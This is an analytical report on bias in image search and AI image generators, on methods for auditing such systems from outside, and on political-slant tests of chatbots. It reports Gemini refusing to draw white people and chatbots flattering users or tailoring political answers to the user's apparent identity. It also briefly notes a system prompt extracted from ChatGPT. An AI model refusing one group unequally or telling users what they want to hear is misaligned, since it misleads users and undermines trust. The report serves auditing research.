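### Google's explanations of odd image results

Google could often give an ordinary explanation for image results that looked suspicious. In January 2019, someone noticed that a search for "white couples" returned many interracial couples, while "black couples" returned only Black couples. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) quotes Google's Danny Sullivan, who said that people rarely write "white" beside a picture of a white couple but do when the couple is mixed. A search for "white couples" therefore finds the mixed couples.

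Outsiders could check explanations of this kind. When searches for "white American doctor" returned pictures of Black doctors, Search Engine Journal (2020) looked at the code of one source page and found those words in a heading near the picture.

Publicity about an odd search result sometimes helped keep it in place. At the 2018 House hearing, Zoe Lofgren asked Pichai why a search for "idiot" brought up pictures of Trump. He answered by describing Google's ordinary ranking process. A reporter who tried the search found that 13 of the top 17 pictures included Trump or his adult sons. Some came from articles about the search result itself, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Googling 'idiot' brings up Trump photos*.

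Other skews came from picture suppliers. The Next Web (2017) investigated why image results for "happy family" showed mostly white people and traced several of the pictures to Getty Images. White families appeared in 87 of Getty's first 100 results for the phrase, and in 95 at its competitor Alamy. Getty's results were less diverse than Google's, so Google's ranking probably didn't create the skew.

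### Gemini and later complaints

Gemini's critics could post its pictures as evidence, without relying on leaked documents. Morris reported that Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and that a former Google engineer complained how hard it was to get the system to acknowledge that white people exist. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that "we definitely messed up". The dispute soon spread to text. NPR reported that when a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. The 2025 executive order on government purchases of AI later referred to the pictures.

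These pictures were less likely to mislead people than some ordinary ones. Almost anyone who asks for an American Founding Father and gets a man in a Native American headdress will notice the mistake. A plausible picture of a CEO or a Viking has no such obvious mistake, so the third premise of the manipulation argument fits it better. Gemini's refusals to draw white people didn't deceive users, who knew they had been refused, but refusing to draw one group more often than another is unequal treatment, even if Google didn't intend it.

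Complaints about other image tools continued, and *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) collects several. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL·E 3 for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends, and the revised prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities. In September 2025, a user of Adobe's Firefly reported unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Individual complaints can't show how common a problem is, but the Firefly complaint fits Friedrich and colleagues' finding, published two months earlier, that Firefly over-diversified more than the other generators they tested.

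Popular AI also describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. They required ChatGPT to specify gender and ancestry when describing people for a picture, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone by the next month. If the extracted text is accurate, OpenAI adopted a numerical target and then dropped it. Its DALL·E 3 system card had not mentioned such a target. This is a stronger example of a hidden change than most of the disputed pictures.

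Rewriting prompts can also take control away from users without changing who appears in the images. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target pictures. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic prompt revision cut its advantage by 58 per cent. That figure covers every kind of revision, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversification alone.

### Why Google could explain search results but not Gemini

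Google gave ordinary explanations for its odd search pages, but it paused Gemini's pictures of people within a day of admitting a problem. One possible reason is that a strange search page has many innocent causes, while a picture of an impossible historical figure has few. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise:

odds after = odds before × P(result | intervention) / P(result | no intervention)

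An unusual result can be weak or very strong evidence of an intervention, depending on how much more likely the intervention makes it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is deliberately changing who appears, which is odds of 1 to 9. If an unusual search page is twice as likely with an intervention as without one, seeing it raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 per cent. If a picture of a Native American Founding Father is 100 times as likely with an intervention, seeing it raises the original odds to 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent.

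This explanation fits the search cases well, because captions, headings and stock photographs accounted for the results. It fits the generator cases less well. Generators make historical mistakes without any instruction to diversify, as FLUX.1 did, so a single unexpected figure is weaker evidence of such an instruction than it seems. But Gemini's critics had evidence of a pattern, since Founding Fathers, popes and German soldiers were all changed in the same direction.

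DALL·E 2 doesn't fit this explanation as well. The stray words on its signs had hardly any innocent cause, yet OpenAI went on to build prompt revision into DALL·E 3. So the lack of likely innocent causes helps explain why people quickly concluded that Gemini's pictures were deliberate, but not why Google backed down. Google probably did so more because the pictures caused offence and because it could pause pictures of people while keeping the rest of Gemini running.

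The same reasoning should make people cautious about clearing search engines of manipulation. If odd results pages usually have innocent causes, people could easily assume that a deliberately altered page has one too.

### The complaint that the changes are cosmetic

Safiya Umoja Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized search companies for doing too little. In 2016, a young man named Kabir Alli posted a comparison of Google's image results for "three black teenagers", which included police mugshots, and "three white teenagers", which showed smiling groups. NDTV reported that Noble believed Google had a responsibility to eliminate racial bias from its algorithm. Her 2018 book, *Algorithms of Oppression*, argues more broadly that commercial search engines reinforce racism and sexism while appearing neutral.

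Alli himself disagreed that Google was racist and put part of the blame on "black males making poor choices". Sullivan offers another kind of defence by attributing the results on the "white couples" page to other people's captions. Both responses address who caused a skew, but Noble's claim is about who should correct it. NDTV also quotes the argument that a system that reproduces social preferences can reproduce discrimination "even in a completely rational way". If so, Google could have had a reason to act even if it had no bad intent.

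Noble asks for the kind of intervention that supporters of the manipulation argument distrust. But a company could partly satisfy both sides by correcting its results and explaining how it did so.

Other critics doubt that companies make such corrections systematically. Baum and Villasenor quote Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, who said that the makers of image generators were "playing whack-a-mole" and responding to whatever people drew most attention to. Baum and Villasenor's own test of DALL·E 3 supports this. Even for "a group of rich people", the wording that triggered a call for diversity, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed any variety of skin tones, and the pictures had a notable lack of people who looked Asian.

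Companies may also give this work too little authority. Fortune (2019) reported that many of Google's product leads adopted its inclusion team's ideas voluntarily, and that only employees whose jobs depended on inclusion work were accountable for it. Erica Joy Baker, a former Google engineer, called the company's efforts fragmented and wanted someone with the authority to insist on priorities.

"Cosmetic" is too harsh a word for some of these changes. Pinterest's re-ranking covered whole categories of search and changed what people saw and saved. It didn't change stock libraries or photographers' habits, but a search company has little control over those. The criticism is stronger against the makers of generators, because they choose their own training data and can retrain their models. Rewriting prompts is cheaper than retraining but doesn't change the model.

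A company that quietly fixed only the queries its critics were likely to try would deserve both complaints, because it would leave most of the skew in place and its corrected pages would mislead anyone who used them to judge the rest.

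## Auditing an intervention from outside

An auditor who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can count pictures to measure how skewed the output is. To find out whether the company has changed that output, and how far the change reaches, the auditor has to make comparisons. They can reword a request, repeat it months later, send it from another place or account, or try a competitor's product. Search researchers used all of these methods before image generators became popular.

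### Adding a country to "CEO"

Google's results for "CEO" improved after a study by Kay and colleagues drew attention in 2015. By 2022, women appeared in the results in about the same proportion as among actual chief executives, according to the University of Washington. Chirag Shah, a professor there, suspected that the fix was only superficial.

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah tested this by adding a country to the search. On both Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost only men, and "CEO UK" returned only men.

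They then ran a larger test with ten occupations that Kay and colleagues had studied, including nurse, engineer and truck driver. They searched for each one with and without "United States" on Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex, and collected up to 200 pictures per search. Adding the country changed the share of women on all four engines, most clearly among the first 50 pictures, but the pattern differed between jobs and engines.

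Searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned different shares of women, even though both terms name the same job. The difference was especially clear with "United States" added, although it shrank as Feng and Shah counted further down the page. This is a reason for caution in comparing older audits. Kay and colleagues' data gave 11 per cent for "CEO", while the Pew team found 10 per cent for "chief executive". Because the search terms differed, the similar figures don't show that results stayed the same between the two audits.

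To score a page, Feng and Shah compared the share of women in the first picture, the first two, the first three and so on with women's share of the workforce. They measured each difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and averaged the results. A page with all its women at the bottom therefore scores worse than one that spreads them out. On Google, "software developer United States" had the worst score, 0.189, followed by "CEO United States" at 0.172. "Engineer United States" had the best, 0.04.

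They also tried three ways to reorder the pages. The first swaps pictures at random, the second does the same but tends to leave the most relevant pictures in place, and the third repeatedly moves up a picture of the gender furthest below its workforce share. For "CEO United States", the strongest random swapping lowered the score only to 0.144, while the third method lowered it to 0.021. Random swapping made the page for truck drivers worse, because its gender balance was already close to that of the workforce.

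The method that used workforce shares improved all ten pages, as expected, because it uses the same target that the score measures. Feng and Shah give no figures for how much it reduces relevance. Still, the result shows that a search company could apply one rule to many queries instead of repairing them one at a time.

Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had fixed the bias unsystematically. Their evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A search for "CEO United States" returned a page of men, but they had no earlier count for that query, so they couldn't tell whether the skew had returned or had never gone away. Google's page for "CEO" might also have improved without a special rule. News articles about the lack of female CEOs put many pictures of women next to the word "CEO", much as articles about the search for "idiot" helped keep Trump's picture in those results.

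### Place, user, chance and time

Results can also change for reasons other than wording. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, controlled for several of these with 240 automated browsers. They assigned ten browsers to each combination of four search engines, two types of browser and three locations (London, Ohio and northern California). The browsers cleared their history and cookies before every search, sent the same query at the same time, and repeated the procedure five days later.

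Using ten identical browsers lets the auditor measure how much results vary by chance. If their results differ from one another by five percentage points, a five-point difference between London and Ohio is weak evidence that location matters. Clearing the cookies removes the effect of past searches, so the audit describes what a user with no search history sees, which may differ from what a regular user sees.

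Ulloa and colleagues searched for terms such as "person" and "intelligent person". They found that women were under-represented and that pictures of women tended to show more of the body and less of the face than pictures of men. A headcount would also miss this difference in framing, which matters because older research links a less prominent face to lower ratings of intelligence.

Repeating a search after five days can reveal the effect of a news story, but not a gradual change in ranking. Auditors need to repeat an old study to detect a gradual change, as Metaxa and colleagues did when they compared Google's results with those from 2013.

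Comparing engines can help locate the cause of a skew. If Google and Bing both show too few women for the same job, the pictures available on the web are a likely source. If only one of them does, its own ranking or index is more likely. The comparison is weaker for Baidu and Yandex in this study because the researchers searched in English, which few of those engines' regular users would do.

Each of these controls has a counterpart in image generation. The auditor can vary the language of the prompt and the location of the account, turn off any memory of earlier chats, generate several pictures per prompt, and record the model version and date.

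### Tracing stereotypes to the prompt rewriter

Aleksandra Urman, one of the researchers on that search audit, later led a September 2026 audit of prompt revision. Her team included Anikó Hannák, who had studied how search engines personalise their results. In this case, researchers as well as methods moved from search to generative AI.

The team's 280 everyday prompts cover 14 topics, such as housing, work and policing. Each prompt appears once in English with no place named and once for each of the 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The team sent the full set to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

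The researchers first measured how much the revised prompt for each place differed in meaning from the revised prompt with no place, where 0 means no difference. The United States had the lowest score on all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), so it was closest to the systems' default. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas.

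The next measure was whether a rewriter used the same few words for a place whatever the topic. It averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. At least one of their ten words, such as "alpine" or "chalet" for Switzerland, appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts. The rewriters also added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti to prompts for Mexico.

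Finding the same stereotypes in the revised prompts and the pictures doesn't prove that the revisions put them there, because the image model might have drawn them anyway. To test this, the team ran the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions through two open generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the team compared the descriptions.

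The score for repeating the same few features rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. For each generator, 13 to 15 words, such as "kangaroo", became significantly more common in the descriptions, and only one or two became less common. Each generator produced both sets of pictures, so its own biases can't explain the difference between the two sets.

This test has several limits:

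- It covers four English-speaking countries and one rewriter, gpt-5.4-nano. It doesn't directly cover DALL·E 3's revisions, Imagen's, or the places with the most repetitive descriptions.
- SDXL and Flux aren't the image models that OpenAI and Google use. The test shows that the revised text can produce stereotypes, but not how much of the stereotyping in the companies' own pictures comes from it.
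- The revised prompts are much longer. A better comparison would include prompts with just as much added detail but no national symbols. Length alone is unlikely to explain the kangaroos, though.
- The vision-language model may describe some pictures wrongly. The researchers checked 150 descriptions by hand and saw no invented stereotypes, but they call this check informal.

They also ran a smaller test on Switzerland to separate the effect of revision from that of language. The generators made images from prompts translated into German, French or Italian, the same prompts in English with "in Switzerland" added, and revised versions of the English prompts. Revision added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while translation added unrelated ones such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This extends the result to one place outside the English-speaking countries.

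The same design would work for auditing who appears in generated images. An auditor could give an open image generator the prompt "a CEO", then give it a commercial system's revision of that prompt, and count the women in each set of images.

### A procedure for image generators

These studies suggest the following steps:

1. State the suspected intervention precisely enough for a result to count against it. "The company diversifies its pictures" is too vague. "The system adds a gender to most requests that leave it open" predicts a mix of men and women among CEOs and gender words in the revised prompts.
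2. Pair open prompts with fixed ones, such as "a CEO" with "a pope", or "a teacher" with "a Black teacher". DivBench's list of subjects is a useful start.
3. Save the revised prompts where the system still returns them, along with the pictures, refusals, settings, model version and date.
4. Test the app and the developer interface separately.
5. Include wordings that the developer is unlikely to have patched.
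6. Repeat the same prompts after every update.
7. Publish the prompts, outputs, labels and code.

For gender, an auditor could read the results like this:

| "A CEO" | "A pope" | Unusual wordings for a CEO | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Men | Mixed | A varied default, or an intervention that takes account of facts |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | An intervention that ignores facts |
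| Mixed | Men | Men | A fix limited to familiar wordings |
| Men | Men | Men | No effective intervention |

The best evidence for testing apps separately comes from text. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their apps and their developer interfaces, and collected 57,000 responses. The chatbots' tendency to side with the user or soften deserved criticism was generally stronger in the apps, but not always. In one exception, a test that presented the same quarrel from each person's side, DeepSeek judged both people to be in the right 43 per cent of the time in its app and 82.3 per cent through the developer interface. An auditor therefore can't test one version and apply a standard correction to estimate the other. Klem and Peters released their software for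 testing apps automatically, which makes separate testing easier.

Finding wordings that an intervention missed takes more ingenuity. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts that didn't mention gender. Classifiers using the image model's internal activity steered the language model towards wordings that would produce mostly men or mostly women. They tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced with Shen and colleagues' method. Prompts written by people produced 49 per cent men, while the prompts found by the search produced 76 per cent. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 per cent.

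Someone outside a company can't read a commercial model's internal activity, but asking a language model to suggest prompts may work nearly as well. In the same test, a version labelled "LLM (biased)", which didn't use the classifiers, reached 73 per cent. These prompts are good for finding gaps in a fix, but they can't be used to estimate how skewed the system is in general, because the search selects prompts that produce skewed results.

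If an auditor publishes its prompts, a developer can patch exactly those. To detect this, the auditor can keep a fixed set of prompts to track changes and write a new set for each round. If results improve after an update on the published prompts but not on the new ones, the developer has probably patched the responses to those prompts more than it has improved the system.

### How many pictures a comparison needs

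Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a generator shows more women among its CEOs in the app than through the developer interface. If the true shares are 30 and 10 per cent, how many pictures does the auditor need from each? The usual formula is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With shares of 10 and 30 per cent:

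*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59

The auditor therefore needs about 60 pictures from the app and 60 from the developer interface. Detecting a smaller difference takes more pictures from each, about 200 to tell 10 from 20 per cent and about 680 to tell 10 from 15 per cent.

In practice, many auditors look at far fewer. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with experience of auditing AI or other algorithms, who most commonly reviewed around 10 pictures at once. One had generated about 30 for each of ten occupations. With 30 pictures per condition, a test has only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 30 per cent. With 10, the chance is below 20 per cent, so failing to find a difference would be almost no evidence that none exists.

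The figure of 60 also applies only to a single comparison. If an auditor tests 20 prompts and none has a real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. Choosing the main comparison in advance or using a stricter threshold reduces this risk.

Checking whether a system meets a target is harder still. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses three verdicts: supported, violated and inconclusive. Suppose the target is 50 per cent women, the auditor accepts a gap of up to 10 points, and 41 per cent of 400 pictures show women. The observed gap of 9 points is within the limit, but the paper's cautious formula gives a margin of about 7 points, so the true gap could be from 2 to 16 points and the verdict is inconclusive. If only 5 per cent of the pictures showed women, the true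 gap would be at least 38 points and the verdict would be violated.

### What outside tests can't show

An audit can show that a system behaves in a certain way without showing whether anyone intended it. The rewriters put snow in so many Finnish scenes that the pattern is certainly systematic, but a language model could have learned that association from its training data without any instruction from OpenAI or Google. The same is true of a rewriter that keeps describing CEOs as women. A leaked instruction or a company statement is much better evidence of what the company intended.

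A missing effect is also hard to interpret. If every generated image of a CEO shows a man after an update, the company may have withdrawn its intervention. But the intervention may still be in place but not triggered by this prompt, or the words it adds to the prompt may not change the images. Without results from before the update, the auditor also cannot rule out that there was never an intervention.

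An auditor can't settle this from the numbers either. In the earlier insertion example, a system added a gender to 80 per cent of prompts, and women made up 41 per cent of the CEOs it showed. Suppose that share falls to 23 per cent after an update. The company may have halved the share of prompts it changes, since (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 50) = 23. Or the rewriter may be the same, while the new image model draws a woman for only 55 per cent of the prompts that ask for one, since 1 + (40 × 0.55) = 23. The auditor would need to see the revised prompts to tell which happened.

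Outside auditors choose their own test prompts, so they cannot tell how often users run into a problem. A generator might do badly on 100 test prompts that hardly anyone types.

### What inside access would add

A company can answer some of these questions easily. It can compare the system with and without the intervention, as Pinterest and LinkedIn did. It can look up when an instruction changed and who approved it. It can also test a sample of real requests and rerun old models that the public can no longer use.

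Inside access would also let auditors examine settings that users of a commercial product may never see, such as the guidance scale, which controls how strictly a diffusion model follows its prompt. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that a method can reduce bias at one setting but not at others. Testing every setting takes a lot of computing, so they propose that the company run an agreed procedure and hand over records of how the pictures formed. The auditor would then check the records, use some of them to train a small model that predicts the results at different settings, and test that model's predictions on the rest.

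This kind of audit still relies on the company to supply honest records. The auditor and the company must also agree on the prompts and the target beforehand, or the company could choose the ones on which it does well. Internal documents would be better evidence of intent than generated images, though employees may have supported the same change for different reasons.

### Testing chatbots for political slant

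Auditors can adapt the same procedure to text, where the most contested interventions concern politics. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published tests of their chatbots' political even-handedness. Both tests compare answers to prompts that approach a subject from opposing sides.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged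 conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which no outsider could have done, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of responses were about politics, up to 1 per cent of those could show signs of bias.

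Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for the Republican and the Democratic approach to health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported:

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
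| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 | 66% | Yes |

The last column makes it hard to rank the models. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so GPT-5 without one may not behave as ChatGPT does. Another concern is that a Claude model graded Claude. Anthropic checked this by using GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar test. The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

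Anthropic's main measure also misses some kinds of slant. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the same party whenever someone asked for its opinion.

Independent tests have produced less favourable results, but some of them depend heavily on wording. In mid-2026, The Washington Post tested several chatbots on contentious questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 per cent of the time. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the newspaper's finding that ChatGPT's model gave exclusively right-leaning positions once. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 24 with only left-leaning arguments,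 five with both sides and one with only right-leaning arguments. With so few questions, the 80 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, found a larger problem. The newspaper had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. The replication removed these conditions one after another, then dropped questions on which few people in one of the parties held the position assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. These are the shares of left-only answers:

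| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under a stricter measure, however, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition showed at least some preference for the left, as did 29.5 per cent of Claude's. So the chatbots usually present both sides when they have room to, but GPT-5.5 still tends to favour the left.

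The user's apparent identity matters even more than the word limit. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, partly because it was already high.

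Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat an anonymous survey question as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer. In a follow-up test, the models did predict that the person asking wanted the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. But the sentence added in the experiment began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could instead have taken as a request to answer from a conservative position. Either way, an auditor who tests with only one kind of user will get a figure that may not apply to others. Search auditors had the same reason to control for personalisation.

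Other tests cover what the companies left out:

- Anthropic concentrated on American politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a test based on a quiz for voters in Denmark's 2022 election, in which all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties.
- Anthropic graded one answer to one prompt at a time. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role-play over several turns, and rewords each scenario to check whether the score stays the same.
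- OpenAI excluded answers that use web search. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and also judged their choice of sources. Ninety per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources, but because that figure combines three faults, it can't be read as a rate of bias.
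- Both companies relied mainly on AI graders. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study that asked people instead, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the chatbots' answers.

Repeating the tests matters here too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots, all except Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

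Outside auditors can sometimes test a text model with and without an intervention, which commercial image generators rarely allow. For example, Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app, including the instructions on political even-handedness, and developers can run the model with or without it. Anyone can therefore run Anthropic's published prompt pairs under both conditions and measure what the instructions change. Detecting a difference between 89 and 94 per cent would take about 480 pairs per condition, and Anthropic has released 1,350.
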